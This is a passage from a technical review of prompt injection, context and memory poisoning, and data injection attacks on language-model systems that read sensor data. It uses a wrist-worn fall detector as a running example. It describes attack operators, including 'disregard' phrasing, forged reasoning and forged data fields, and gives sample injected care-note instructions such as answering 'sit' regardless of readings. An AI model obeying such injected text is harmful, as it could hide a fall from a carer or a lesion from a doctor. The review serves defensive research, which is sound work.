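To judge a model's reasoning, an experimenter has to compare its answer with what the altered data imply. In *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about numerical series. They kept each question fixed and altered the numbers in six ways: shuffling them, flattening them to their mean, replacing them with noise, swapping in another sample's series, setting them to zero or removing them. For some questions comparing two series, they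 could work out the new correct answer. Where that answer had changed, every system gave the new one more often than the old one. A study that marks every departure from the original answer as a failure would count these correct updates as errors. That scoring is a fair way to measure harm to the man with the wrist monitor, who has fallen whatever the false readings imply, but it is weak evidence that the model reasoned badly.

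The same experiments show that a stable score can be misleading. One system, ChatTS, recognised patterns with 59.91% accuracy with the series and 59.23% without it, yet 30.5% of its answers changed. When Chen and colleagues removed the series from an anomaly-detection task, three systems called every sample normal and ChatTS called every sample anomalous. When zeros replaced the readings, all four scored 45.61%, the same score a system would get by calling every sample normal. An attacker who wanted to hide a fault might therefore do better to blank the readings than to calculate a subtle change, provided that no ordinary software raised an alarm over the blank readings.

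Insensitivity to altered readings can also be a weakness. *BEDTime* (2025), a benchmark for matching time series with descriptions, found that multiplying every value by as much as 100 had little effect on accuracy. This is desirable if the question is whether a line rises or falls, but a fall detector has to distinguish a peak of 3.4 g from one of 0.34 g.

### Whether false readings are prompt injection

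Researchers disagree about what to call these attacks, and some use terms inconsistently within a single paper. Dorzhiev uses "prompt injection" for any manipulation of inputs that end up in the prompt, including sensor data. But he describes the false scans more precisely as "context poisoning", and he keeps "indirect prompt injection" for text that arrives through a camera or microphone. Huang and colleagues define prompt injection as malicious input that makes a model deviate from its intended objectives, yet they include blurred camera images and ghost obstacles made from false laser data, which can leave the objective unchanged. Wang and colleagues count signal noise as prompt injection but also state that a prompt is "not merely IMU data".

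Other work, such as *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), lists indirect prompt injection and adversarial sensor attacks separately. It describes prompt injection as inserting instructions, which may arrive through web pages, logs or even sensor inputs, and a sensor attack as manipulating the signal. Liu and colleagues also define prompt injection by its embedded instructions and treat it as a different kind of attack from their own. Power engineers have an older term, "false data injection", for attacks that don't require a language model. *GridAnchor* (2026) explains that such attacks on electricity grids can be built to pass the statistical tests that operators use to find bad measurements.

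One argument for the broad usage is that whoever controls the scans in Dorzhiev's robot also controls part of the system prompt, which normally carries the operator's authority. But if the software describes each of the eight directions as either clear or close, as in the experiment, the attacker can only choose among 2⁸ = 256 fixed descriptions.

The narrow usage is more helpful for choosing a defence. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly would ignore a hostile command in a care note but would still stop for a false obstacle. A filter that searches for suspicious phrases would find none in a report that the front is blocked. Authenticated messages, comparison between sensors and tests of physical plausibility work better against false readings but offer little protection against a hostile command in a genuine care note.

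The type of sensor does not determine whether an attack falsifies a reading or delivers an instruction. An attacker can dazzle a robot's camera to falsify its reading, or show the same camera a sign instructing the robot to go elsewhere. The sign is prompt injection under both usages of the term.

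## Replacing or bending the assigned task

In task redirection, an attacker who can get text into the prompt may be able to change the question the designers set for the model, which false readings do not do. The answer can then be wrong even when the readings are accurate. On the wrist monitor, the attacker's text would most likely enter through the care note, which the software copies into the context.

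### Two tasks in one prompt

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* treats the attack as a combination of two tasks, each with an instruction and data. The target task, which the user wants done, has the instruction *s*ᵗ and the data *x*ᵗ. The attacker's injected task has the instruction *s*ᵉ and the data *x*ᵉ. (Here *x* stands for text, not for a sensor signal.) An attack operator *A* turns these pieces into compromised data:

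*x*′ = *A*(*x*ᵗ, *s*ᵉ, *x*ᵉ)

The application puts its own instruction in front as usual and sends *p*′ = *s*ᵗ ⊕ *x*′ to the model.

The simplest operator appends one task to the other, so *x*′ = *x*ᵗ ⊕ *s*ᵉ ⊕ *x*ᵉ. Other operators make the change of task more convincing by inserting between the two a special character such as a line break, an instruction to disregard what came before, or a fake reply that makes the target task look finished. An operator that combined all of these outperformed the others in tests on ten models and seven tasks.

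In the paper's main example, a screening application asks whether a job applicant has three years' experience with a piece of software, and the applicant hides text in the résumé to change the answer. The injected instruction is to print, and the injected data is the word "yes". Printing a fixed answer can therefore count as a task of its own. On the wrist monitor, *s*ᵗ is *s*, *x*ᵗ is *d* ⊕ *c*, and *x*ᵉ could be the word "sit".

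The job applicant cannot edit the application's instruction and is assumed not to know it. Wang and colleagues keep the injected instruction and data but allow the attacker to know and edit the application's instruction. Their operator for the prompt path takes the whole prompt, including *s*: *p*′ = *A*(*p*, *s*ᵉ, *x*ᵉ).

The formula for a composite attack is harder to interpret. It defines the complete prompt as the description joined with two separators, a fake reply, a sentence dismissing the task, and the injected instruction and data. Taken literally, this leaves out *s*, so the attacker has no assigned task to override. The formula makes more sense if it describes only the compromised data, which follows the monitor's instruction. The 2023 paper uses a very similar sequence this way.

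### When a model treats text as an instruction

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, define instruction injection by an equivalence. If *a* is the attacker's text and it sits in the wrist monitor's context, their condition becomes:

*f*(*s* ⊕ *d* ⊕ (*c* ⊕ *a*)) ≈ *f*((*s* ⊕ *a*) ⊕ *d* ⊕ *c*)

The model answers almost as if the operator had written *a* into the instruction. Choi and colleagues contrast this with forged data, which the model treats as trusted while it continues the assigned task.

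The equivalence needs a further condition, because a model that ignored *a* in both places would also satisfy it. When *a* appears in the instruction, it must change the answer. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) built this requirement into a test in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, attaching short requests, called probes, to ordinary tasks. In one case the model had to judge the sentiment of a passage that ended by asking what a group of crows is called. The word "murder" would otherwise be very unlikely to appear in the model's answer, so its presence shows that the model carried out the request.

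Zverev and colleagues put each probe once in the instruction and once in the data. The separation score is based only on the probes that a model carried out when they were in the instruction, and is the percentage of those that it did not carry out when they were in the data. Nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2% on 9,160 test items, so even the best model carried out more than a quarter of these probes when they appeared in the data.

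The test was somewhat harsh because it put the data in the user's message, where training teaches models to look for requests. Telling GPT-4 which part to obey raised its score from 20.8% to 95.3%, although GPT-4 had also helped to generate the test. Fine-tuning seven smaller models raised their average score from 37.5% to 95.5%, but it also made them worse at following legitimate requests. The share of probes they carried out when the probe was in the instruction fell from 67.8% to 50.0%. All nine models are now old, so the scores are mainly useful as early evidence that the problem exists.

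### How much of the task survives

A redirected model may abandon its task or keep most of it. Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, a defence for software agents, distinguish full redirection to an unrelated task, partial deviation, and unintended actions added to the intended ones. The 2023 formalization adds an attacker who wants only a limited change to the correct answer, such as "non-spam" for "spam". Applied to the wrist monitor at the moment of the fall, these outcomes look like this:

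| Outcome | Request in the care note | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Task replaced | Summarise the note instead | A summary with no label |
| Task partly altered | Count a fall only after a full minute without movement | Any label except "fall" |
| Task supplemented | Write a poem as well | "fall", followed by a poem |
| Answer dictated | Answer "sit" whatever the readings show | "sit" |

Under the partly altered task, the model would still classify activity, but it could never assign the one label that matters. That label now requires a minute without movement, which sounds like a reasonable precaution but can't be observed in a four-second block.

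The effect on the carer also depends on the software that reads the output. If it accepts only the five permitted words, it rejects "fall" followed by a poem, and no alarm sounds even though the model recognised the fall. If it searches the output for the word "fall", the alarm still sounds despite the poem, but a summary that mentions last year's fall would raise a false alarm.

One defence in the 2023 benchmark checks whether the output is a valid answer to the target task. On the wrist monitor, this would catch the summary and the poem. It would miss a dictated "sit" and any label produced under the altered rule, because both are valid answers. Those two outcomes are also the most useful to someone who wants to hide a fall. Agent-Sentry would not help either, because it intercepts actions, and Sequeira and colleagues exclude attacks that change only the text of an answer.

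Under the 2023 definition, "fall" followed by a poem would be a failed attack, because the model must do the injected task *instead of* the target task. But Zverev and colleagues would count it as a failure to separate instructions from data. Four of the nine sample answers they print for the crow question contain the word "murder", and all four also give the sentiment. Larger models tended to separate instructions from data less well than smaller ones in the same family, and Zverev and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models are better at doing two tasks at once.

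### Attacks that choose an answer and attacks that distract

Five attacks in Wang and colleagues' catalogue act on the task itself, but only two give the attacker an obvious way to choose the answer. "Prompt concatenation" appends an instruction meant to override the original, and that instruction can name a label. "CoT interference" appends a false chain of thought (CoT), the intermediate reasoning that some models write before they answer, and that reasoning can end in a label. The catalogue specifies no label for either attack, so an experimenter would have to add one before measuring targeted success.

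"Task injection" appends an unrelated request, in the example given, for a poem, and "multi-task blending" asks for several subtasks at once. Neither attack steers the model toward a particular activity label. If the model answers "stand" instead of "fall", the error is a side effect that the attacker could not have planned. The poem request begins with "also", so a model that complied fully would write the poem and still give the correct label.

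"Role confusion" replaces the role that the prompt assigns to the model, for example with that of a novelist. A model in that role might describe the bathroom instead of naming an activity, but the role does not make it more likely to answer "sit" than "walk". The operator also has to edit existing text. Someone writing a care note could only claim that the role had changed. Under the 2023 definition, in which the attacker cannot change the instruction, replacing the role would not count as prompt injection.

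Wang and colleagues write that an attack succeeds when the output matches the injected objective, but they calculate the success rate from correct predictions that become incorrect. These criteria can give opposite results for the distracting attacks. A request for a poem would count as a success if it produced a wrong label and no poem, but not if it produced the right label and a poem.

### Why models mistake data for instructions

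In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models rely on the markers that separate system text, user text, tool output and the model's own reasoning. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each kind of marker. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe (unrelated to the probes of Zverev and colleagues), to identify the marker from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the markers' effects on the activations.

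Ye and colleagues applied a classifier to a conversation about gardening. With the correct markers, it gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% without markers and 85% when markers labelled the whole conversation as the user's text. Style seems to have determined how the model represented the text, and the markers made almost no difference. They also use the term "role confusion", but for a model's mistake about who is speaking, not for an edit to its assigned role.

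Commands hidden in outside material had a similar effect. Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarise web pages that contained an order to upload a secret file, and varied the words around the order. In 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the order registered least strongly as the user's text and 70% when it registered most strongly. The wrist monitor might likewise follow a care note more often if it is phrased like the operator's instruction.

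Ye and colleagues also forged reasoning in the style of the target model. Six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of harmful requests when these were stated plainly or used standard tricks, but average compliance rose to 60% when forged reasoning was added. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones. When another model reworded the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the style, success fell from 61% to 10%. This suggests that the generic false reasoning in Wang and colleagues' catalogue may be weaker than reasoning that imitates a particular model. But persuading a model to drop a refusal is different from persuading it to disregard a 3.4 g impact, and Ye and colleagues did not test sensor readings.

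Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist injection mainly by recognising familiar attacks, not by recognising where text comes from. Their best evidence is that a plain order to upload a file almost always failed, except on one model, while the same order with forged reasoning succeeded in 56–70% of attempts. A model that had identified the web page containing the order as outside material should have ignored both versions. The explanation also fits Choi and colleagues' finding that state-of-the-art defences for agents held the success rate of ordinary instruction injection to between 0.0% and 0.7%. A low success rate for known attacks does not show that a defence will stop an unfamiliar one. However, Ye and colleagues measured activations in only four models, and rewording a forgery may change more than its style.

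### Detecting a change of task

Two years earlier, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, had already used activations to detect injected instructions. They define task drift as any deviation from the user's instructions that outside data causes, even a harmless one. It has nothing to do with sensor drift. Their detector records the activations at the last token twice, first with the instruction alone and then with the data added, and takes the difference. For the wrist monitor, writing *h* for the activations, this would be:

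Δ = *h*(*s* ⊕ *d* ⊕ *c*) − *h*(*s*)

A linear classifier then classifies Δ as the effect of clean data or of data containing another task. On six models, the area under the ROC curve exceeded 0.99, meaning that a randomly chosen poisoned input scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one more than 99% of the time. The training data contained no jailbreaks or malicious instructions, but the test data did, so the detector could not have memorised those attacks.

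The classifier learned to separate clean data from poisoned data, whether or not the model carried out the injected task. A high score therefore shows that an injected instruction is detectable in the model's activations, but not that it changed the output. The method also needs access to those activations, which users of a closed model do not have.

Later work gives reason for caution about such scores. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) argue that tests should include varied tasks and attacks adapted to the defence, and should check that the model remains useful. When they tested existing defences this way, the defences were less successful than earlier studies had reported. Ye and colleagues suggest another detector that would flag text whose style implies a different source from the one its marker indicates, but they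 leave it as an open question.

Even with a perfect detector, the carer would not know what had happened. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing defences, separates detection from prevention, which aims to let the model complete its task despite the injected text. If the wrist monitor discarded every suspicious prompt, an attacker could stop its alerts by writing an obvious injection into the care note. The software would need to raise an alert of its own or classify the readings again without the note.

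### Text that dictates a diagnosis

Some of the clearest evidence that attackers can dictate a model's answer comes from medical imaging. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including scans, endoscopy, tissue slides and photographs of skin. They asked four vision-language models, which take both images and text, to describe each image using a fixed template. They injected an instruction to name the organ but report that it looked healthy, placing it in the written prompt, the image itself or the preceding image.

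| Model | Lesions missed without injection | Lesions missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Reka Core missed the most lesions under attack, but it also missed the most without an attack. The injection affected GPT-4o most, raising its miss rate by 67 percentage points. The models still described an image, as asked, so a doctor would have received an ordinary-looking report with the wrong finding.

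The attack could work even when the text was hard for a person to see. Small or low-contrast lettering worked about as well as large, clear lettering on GPT-4o and Reka Core, though low contrast weakened the attack on both Claude models. Asking a second instance of the model to look for malicious content and correct the first answer did not solve the problem for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. An instruction to behave ethically reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%.

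The control images had no added text, so the study cannot separate the effect of the instruction from that of any distracting text. It also cannot show whether an attacker could make a model report a lesion that isn't there, because every image showed a cancer. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on surgical video, addressed the second question by overlaying text that falsely reported either bleeding or no bleeding. The false text lowered Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 1.00 to 0.42 on clips with bleeding and from 0.70 to 0.03 on clips without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted best, but its accuracy still fell from 1.00 to 0.77 and from 0.90 to 0.67, respectively. Each figure comes from only ten clips.

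When asked to reason step by step, the models also made mistakes about the flow and quantity of blood before giving a wrong verdict. Zhang and colleagues infer that the text disrupted the models' perception instead of only overriding the final answer. That is possible, but the models could also have generated intermediate answers to match the false report.

The surgical text also differs from the text in the cancer study, where Clusmann and colleagues instructed the model what to report. "No bleeding detected" is a claim about the patient, and a model can accept it as true while still doing its assigned task. One version of the attack imitated the device information that surgical equipment displays on screen, which a model might reasonably treat as evidence if it were genuine.

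## Shifting meanings and contaminating context

Like the false captions on the surgical video, text in the wrist monitor's prompt can mislead the model without giving it an order. The attacker changes what words in the prompt mean or what the model treats as fact about the wearer. The model still tries to choose among the five activities, so checking whether it has abandoned its task does not detect the attack.

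### Four meanings of drift

Wang and colleagues use "semantic drift" in two senses. In their threat model, it is part of a broad goal in which the attacker contaminates the context or the meaning of the labels, which shifts the boundary between answers. In their catalogue, it is the name of a single operator, *d*′ = Hedge(*d*), which weakens the descriptive words. "Hedging" is a clearer name for the operator, and using it would let "semantic drift" refer only to the goal.

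The paper says hybrid attacks are severe because they disturb the sensor data and the prompt at once, but only one of the three attacks that the catalogue lists as hybrid alters the sensor data. The formula for hedging changes only the description, and the formula for mislabelled examples only adds text to the prompt.

Sensor drift, unlike semantic drift, is a slow ramp added to the readings. Wang and colleagues blur the two when they remark that the ramp makes the generated descriptions "drift semantically". After sensor drift, the translator *g* correctly describes a false signal, whereas in semantic drift the signal can be genuine but the words no longer convey it. Abdelnabi and colleagues use "task drift" to mean a departure from the user's instructions. A monitor that answers "sit" because its description no longer mentions the impact shows no task drift, because it followed its instructions.

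### Five ways to move an answer

Five attacks in the catalogue target meaning or context. The catalogue gives only formulas and brief explanations, so the wrist-monitor examples here are hypothetical.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | On the wrist monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | A key word in the description | A "peak" becomes a "rise" |
| Hedging | The strength of the descriptive words | An impact becomes "some movement" |
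| Conflicting labels | Labels added to the prompt | The same readings carry both "sit" and "fall" |
| Misleading context | Background added to the prompt | A note says he often knocks the device on the basin |
| Mislabelled example | A sample reading added to the prompt | A dip and a peak appear with the label "sit" |

Synonym replacement and hedging require access to the description, but the author of a care note could attempt the other three attacks. The attacks also differ in how well they steer the model towards a chosen answer. An attacker can give a mislabelled example the label they want, whereas conflicting labels create ambiguity without favouring any answer.

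Swapping in a synonym could be enough to change a model's answer. Arrotta and colleagues saw the same effect by accident, when the wording "on" a transport route led their model to rule out driving. Mislabelled examples are a more obvious threat. Nearly all of DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on letters of the alphabet came from a few labelled examples, and a model that depends so heavily on correct examples may be influenced just as strongly by false ones. If a prompt originally had no examples, the attacker's would be the only one.

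Misleading context is the hardest of the five to filter because it doesn't have to look like an attack. A note saying that the man knocks his wrist on the basin may be true. The software can't tell from the sentence alone, so it would have to ask someone who knows him.

### From a changed word to a missed fall

Suppose the attacker has taken over the part of the phone app that passes the description on. The man falls, and *g* correctly reports a dip to 0.3 g and a peak of 3.4 g. The attacker's software then replaces that line, and the model receives this one:

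> In the last 4 seconds of readings, acceleration stays close to normal, eases off briefly, rises somewhat and settles. After that the wrist hardly moves.

Hardly any of this is outright false, since acceleration did ease off and did rise. But the words now describe a man lowering himself onto a seat at least as well as a man hitting the floor. The context, a bathroom at 07:10, had made a fall more plausible, but it also fits sitting down. The model outputs "sit", so the carer receives no alert.

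Hedging should do the most damage to systems that describe readings only in words, such as "large fluctuations" in one of Wang and colleagues' sample prompts. If the attacker writes that acceleration "perhaps peaks at 3.4 g", the figure is still there, and a model that can interpret it can discount the "perhaps". Designers can therefore weaken the attack by keeping the figures in the prompt, provided that the attacker cannot delete them.

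An attacker with this much control could write that the wrist had been at rest throughout, but someone who later compares the log with the raw readings may mistake a hedged description for a clumsy summary rather than a lie. Vagueness could also help against an automatic comparison. The defence in *AegisAgent* computes a mismatch score between features of the signal and the context it extracts from the prompt, and it reports a conflict when the score exceeds 0.35. A weak but roughly true description might stay under such a threshold when an outright contradiction would exceed it.

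### Altered text that trains a classifier

The harm from the attacks described so far lasts only as long as the altered prompt. If the attacker leaves, the next description is accurate and the next fall raises the alarm. Changed wording does longer-lasting harm when a system uses text to make training data, as IMUGPT 2.0 does.

In *IMUGPT 2.0*, Leng, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024) generate virtual sensor data to relieve the shortage of labelled motion recordings. A language model writes many descriptions of people performing an activity, and a second model, T2M-GPT, turns each description into a sequence of three-dimensional poses. A filter removes sequences that do not match the activity. Other software then calculates what an IMU on the moving body would have recorded. An ordinary classifier trains on these virtual readings, which can be combined with real ones.

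Let *G* denote the whole chain from a text *t* to a virtual signal. Each training item is a pair (*G*(*t*), *y*), where *y* is the activity. If an attacker changes the text to *t*′, the item becomes (*G*(*t*′), *y*), and the signal no longer matches its label. A classifier trained on such items can later misread a genuine signal from any wearer, with no attacker present and no prompt for a filter to inspect. Cleaning the inputs does not help at that stage, so someone has to find the bad items and retrain the classifier.

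Wang and colleagues found in a case study that replacing "walking forward" with "moving straight" produced movements that did not match the intended activity. A misspelt "sitting" produced irrelevant movements, and a request to walk clockwise and counter-clockwise at once produced contradictory trajectories. The researchers attribute these errors to the motion model, whose predicted joint velocities became unstable, making poses jump or become physically impossible. Classifiers trained on the resulting data lost more than 30 percentage points of accuracy under combined attacks.

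The synonym result is surprising because Leng and colleagues deliberately ask the language model for varied wording, so that the classifier learns to recognise the many ways people walk. One more paraphrase should do little harm. Perhaps "moving straight" is too vague for the motion model, in which case the problem is less the attack than a component that any careless user could upset. Leng and colleagues built their filter to catch failures of this kind, but Wang and colleagues describe the pipeline they attacked only as "unprotected" and do not say whether the filter was running. They also do not say how much real data, if any, was mixed with the virtual data. Both details would affect how far the result applies to a working system.

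An attacker can also leave the signal alone and change its label. *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* (Mithsara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of doing this. In targeted flipping, the attacker swaps labels between similar activities, such as sitting and standing, whose overlapping readings make the false labels hard to spot. In random flipping, the attacker assigns arbitrary labels, which are easier to detect but make it harder for the classifier to learn any consistent pattern. For a fall detector, the natural targeted flip would be between falling and sitting down abruptly.

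Mithsara and colleagues use a language model as the defence. The model receives a window of sensor data with its label, judges whether someone has tampered with the label, and proposes a correction. In some versions the prompt also contains correctly labelled examples from a pool. If an attacker could alter that pool, the defence would be vulnerable to the mislabelled-example attack.

### Memory that outlasts the attacker

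An attack can also do lasting harm without any training if the system reads its context from a store, as some activity recognition systems already do. The system that preceded *RAG-HAR+* (2026) computes statistics from a window of readings, looks up similar labelled windows in a database and puts them in the prompt as evidence. This is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches relevant material for the model before it answers. *OntoAR-HAR* (2026) adds a memory of observations about the individual user. Neither work studies attacks, but in both designs one false entry could affect how the model interprets many readings.

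Looking up entries by similarity also gives the attacker a trigger without extra work. If someone stores a window with a dip and a peak under the label "sit", the system retrieves that entry when the man falls but not while he eats breakfast. *RAG-HAR+* sends only ambiguous windows to the language model and settles clear ones by a vote among the retrieved neighbours. Several false neighbours could therefore decide the answer without any prompt reaching the model, which would be ordinary data poisoning. *OntoAR-HAR* narrows the choice step by step through a tree of activities, so a false example near the top could exclude the right label from every later step unless the system can go back.

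*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for software agents with memory, gives a notation for the delay. Let *M*ₜ be the contents of memory after session *t*. Before each session, a retrieval function *ρ* selects context from what the previous session left behind. On the wrist monitor, with the current description *d*ₜ as the query, this would be:

*c*ₜ = *ρ*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *d*ₜ)

Suppose a visitor leaves a note on Monday saying that hard knocks in the bathroom are normal for this man, and the software saves a summary of the note. On Thursday he falls, *ρ* returns the summary, and the model classifies the impact as another knock. Thursday's instruction and readings are genuine, and the visitor may be far away by then.

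For this to work, three things have to go right for the attacker, and *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) measures them separately. The false information has to enter the memory, a later query has to retrieve it, and the model has to act on it. The stored entry need not repeat the attacker's words, since software often summarises what it saves, as long as the meaning survives. The overall chance of success is a product:

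P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, once written) × P(used, once retrieved)

A high success rate at one stage can therefore overstate the success of the whole attack. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted false memories about users through documents and web pages. GPT-5.5 stored them in up to 99.8% of cases and Kimi-K2.6 in up to 95%. Once such a memory was retrieved in a conversation, the models took the action the attacker intended in 60–89% of evaluations. If a system stored 95% of the false memories, retrieved 50% of those and acted on 60% of the ones it retrieved, the attack would succeed 28.5% of the time. The 50% retrieval rate is hypothetical, and the real rate would depend heavily on the wording of the memory and of the later query.

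*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests memory contamination with the false fact, rule or forged authorization already in memory, so its success rates leave out the difficulty of planting the entry. An undefended software agent did what the attacker wanted in 63.9% of cases. Three hand-written defences lowered this to between 36.5% and 57.3%. The paper's own defence, which revises itself after failures, lowered it further, but the size of the improvement is unclear because the text reports 6.7% and the main table 13.9%. When GPT-5.5 was used to revise the defence, the success rate fell to 20.3%, but the agent completed only 7.2% of its users' tasks under attack, down from 57.8%. A defence like that could protect a fall detector from false memories but leave it of little use to the carer.

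*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports an average attack success rate of 50.46% on two agents. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that read and write their memory more freely. The paper attributes the weakness to retrieval that does not verify where an entry came from. Existing defences against prompt injection only partly protected the agents. This is to be expected, because a filter that checks inputs when the memory is retrieved would find only a note from the system's own records.

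*AegisAgent* also has such a store. It saves past prompts, repairs and answers, and compares new prompts with stored examples assumed to be clean. It applies its cleaning operations to stored records before reusing them, but none of Wang and colleagues' fifteen attacks targets the store, so it is unknown how well this works against an attacker who tries to corrupt those examples.

### A poisoned reference library

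*RAG-targeted Adversarial Attack on LLM-based Threat Detection and Mitigation Framework* (Ikbarieh, Aryal and Gupta, November 2025) reports a test of poisoned reference material in a system that interprets network traffic from connected household and industrial devices. The system is similar to the wrist monitor but is not a body sensor. An ordinary classifier labels the traffic, for instance as port scanning, in which an intruder probes a machine for open services. The software then fetches a description of that attack type from a knowledge base, along with the specifications of the device that has to respond. ChatGPT-5 Thinking receives all of this with the traffic measurements, explains what is happening and recommends countermeasures.

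The researchers could not inspect ChatGPT-5 Thinking, so they prepared their edits on a substitute, a small language model called BERT. They had another model write 30 paraphrases of each of 18 descriptions and trained BERT to identify the type of attack from the text, which it did with 97.22% accuracy. An algorithm called TextFooler then replaced influential words with near-synonyms, under constraints on meaning and grammar, until BERT identified the wrong type. The researchers replaced the original descriptions in the knowledge base with the altered ones.

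The description of port scanning needed five substitutions, the fewest of all. "Ports" became "interfaces", and BERT now took the text for vulnerability scanning. With the altered text, ChatGPT-5 Thinking still picked out the same suspicious measurements, but it wrote about exposed interfaces instead of linking them to a port scan, and it left out a tool made specifically for detecting port scans. Ikbarieh and colleagues lowered its score from 10 to 8. Across all types of attack, they and a panel of eight language models gave these average scores out of 10:

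| Dataset | Scored by | Before | After | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoTset | Language models | 9.85 | 9.23 | 0.62 |
| Edge-IIoTset | Researchers | 9.73 | 8.69 | 1.04 |
| CICIoT2023 | Language models | 9.69 | 8.62 | 1.07 |
| CICIoT2023 | Researchers | 9.67 | 8.43 | 1.24 |

Ikbarieh and colleagues fairly call the damage "measurable, albeit limited". One reason it was limited is that the prompt still named the type of attack correctly in its opening sentence. The prompt also contained genuine measurements, and the model had its own knowledge of port scanning to weigh against the one blurred paragraph. A fall detector that relied on its reference library for the description of a fall would have fewer other sources of information.

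Even the modest drop may be partly an artefact. The researchers did the human scoring themselves, knowing what they were looking for, and the printed template for the judging models always puts the pre-attack answer first. The study also had no harmless-paraphrase control to show how much scores vary without an attack. The edits were less faithful than the phrase "meaning-preserving" suggests. In networking, a port and an interface are different things, so substituting one for the other is semantic drift in the broad sense.

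The study reports scores, not a success rate, so its results cannot be compared directly with those for other kinds of retrieval poisoning. Ikbarieh and colleagues cite *PoisonedRAG*, in which five texts planted among millions achieved a 90% success rate. In that attack, the added texts must both be retrieved and steer the model to a chosen answer. Ikbarieh and colleagues instead replaced the entry the software was certain to retrieve, which would require an attacker to have permission to overwrite the library.

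### False data taken for trusted data

A care note can give the model false information about the note's origin as well as about the man. Agent data injection, a type of attack that Choi and colleagues introduced in July 2026, makes a model mistake untrusted text for data supplied by the system, such as the author of a comment or the record of an earlier step. The model continues with its assigned task but relies on the forged data.

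Their formal account divides the data into a trusted and an untrusted part. On the wrist monitor, the trusted context *c*ᵀ might hold the author and time of a note, which the software fills in, and the untrusted context *c*ᵁ holds the text of the note. The attacker adds *a* to the text. If data injection succeeds, the model answers almost as if *a* had been in the trusted part:

*f*(*s* ⊕ *d* ⊕ *c*ᵀ ⊕ (*c*ᵁ ⊕ *a*)) ≈ *f*(*s* ⊕ *d* ⊕ (*c*ᵀ ⊕ *a*) ⊕ *c*ᵁ)

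Under instruction injection the left side is the same, but on the right *a* joins the instruction *s* instead of *c*ᵀ.

A visitor's note that falsely says the man often knocks his wrist is misleading context, even if the model accepts it as true. It becomes data injection if the model treats the statement as an entry by the man's doctor. Choi and colleagues draw a similar line by excluding invented experience in a résumé, which a screening model treats as the applicant's own claim. The most useful forgery for attacking a sensing system would probably be a false reading. The description *d* and the note reach the model in one sequence, so text in the note that resembled the monitor's output might pass for a later measurement, though nobody has reported testing this.

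The attack imitates the marks that divide structured data into records and fields. A conventional program recognises only exact marks, so it can neutralise a forged one by altering it slightly. A language model interprets marks by resemblance, and Choi and colleagues found that even inexact imitations could work. They gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google data in JSON, a common format for structured records, and asked questions such as who wrote the first comment. The models returned the attacker's data in 31.3–43.3% of attempts. When the forged fields did not form a complete record, the rate dropped to 11.8–20.0%.

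They then gave GPT-5.2 tools and a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Data injection succeeded in 49.1% of attempts without added defences and in up to 50.0% with them, while the same defences held instruction injection to 0.0–0.7%. A filter trained to recognise injected instructions detected none of the 108 forgeries, which contained no instructions. The comparison somewhat favours the new attack, because the instruction injections came from an existing benchmark and the forgeries were made for this test. Still, a defence that checks only whether data is posing as an instruction does not stop data injection, however accurate that check is.

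One defence stopped every forgery by tracking where each piece of data came from and restricting what the agent could do with it. However, the agent then completed 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without the defence. Another defence adds an unpredictable code to the genuine field names so that an outsider cannot imitate them. In the simulated tasks, this lowered the attackers' success rate to 28.7%, and the agent still completed 83.3% of its ordinary tasks. Most of the attacks that still succeeded added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as a list of payments to be summed. A monitor that summarised a day's readings might be vulnerable in the same way, since one invented entry could change the total without replacing any genuine reading.

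All of these tests were on software agents. Outside the simulation, Choi and colleagues demonstrated the attack on web agents, which clicked on page elements the attacker had chosen, and on coding agents, which treated a stranger's comment as if the project's maintainer had written it. The coding agents asked their users for permission before running a command, but they justified the request with the same misreading, so a user had little reason to refuse. Similarly, a carer who asked the wrist monitor why it had reported "sit" could receive an equally reasonable explanation based on an entry falsely attributed to a doctor.

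## Injected commands that reach robots and devices

A wrong label suppresses one alert, while an injected command could suppress all later alerts, but only if some software acts on what the model writes. The wrist monitor described so far has no such software because it accepts only the five labels. If its makers connected the model to the alarm settings so that the carer could change them by typing a request, an instruction in the care note to switch off the alerts could also take effect. Similarly, an injected command could trigger a maintenance order in a factory or make a robot move.

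### From a sign to a motor

Huang and colleagues divide a robot run by a language model into modules. The planning module, which contains the language model, breaks a request into steps. A translation module converts the steps into calls that the robot's software accepts, and the motors and grippers execute them. Sensors send data about the result to the planner, which may then revise its plan.

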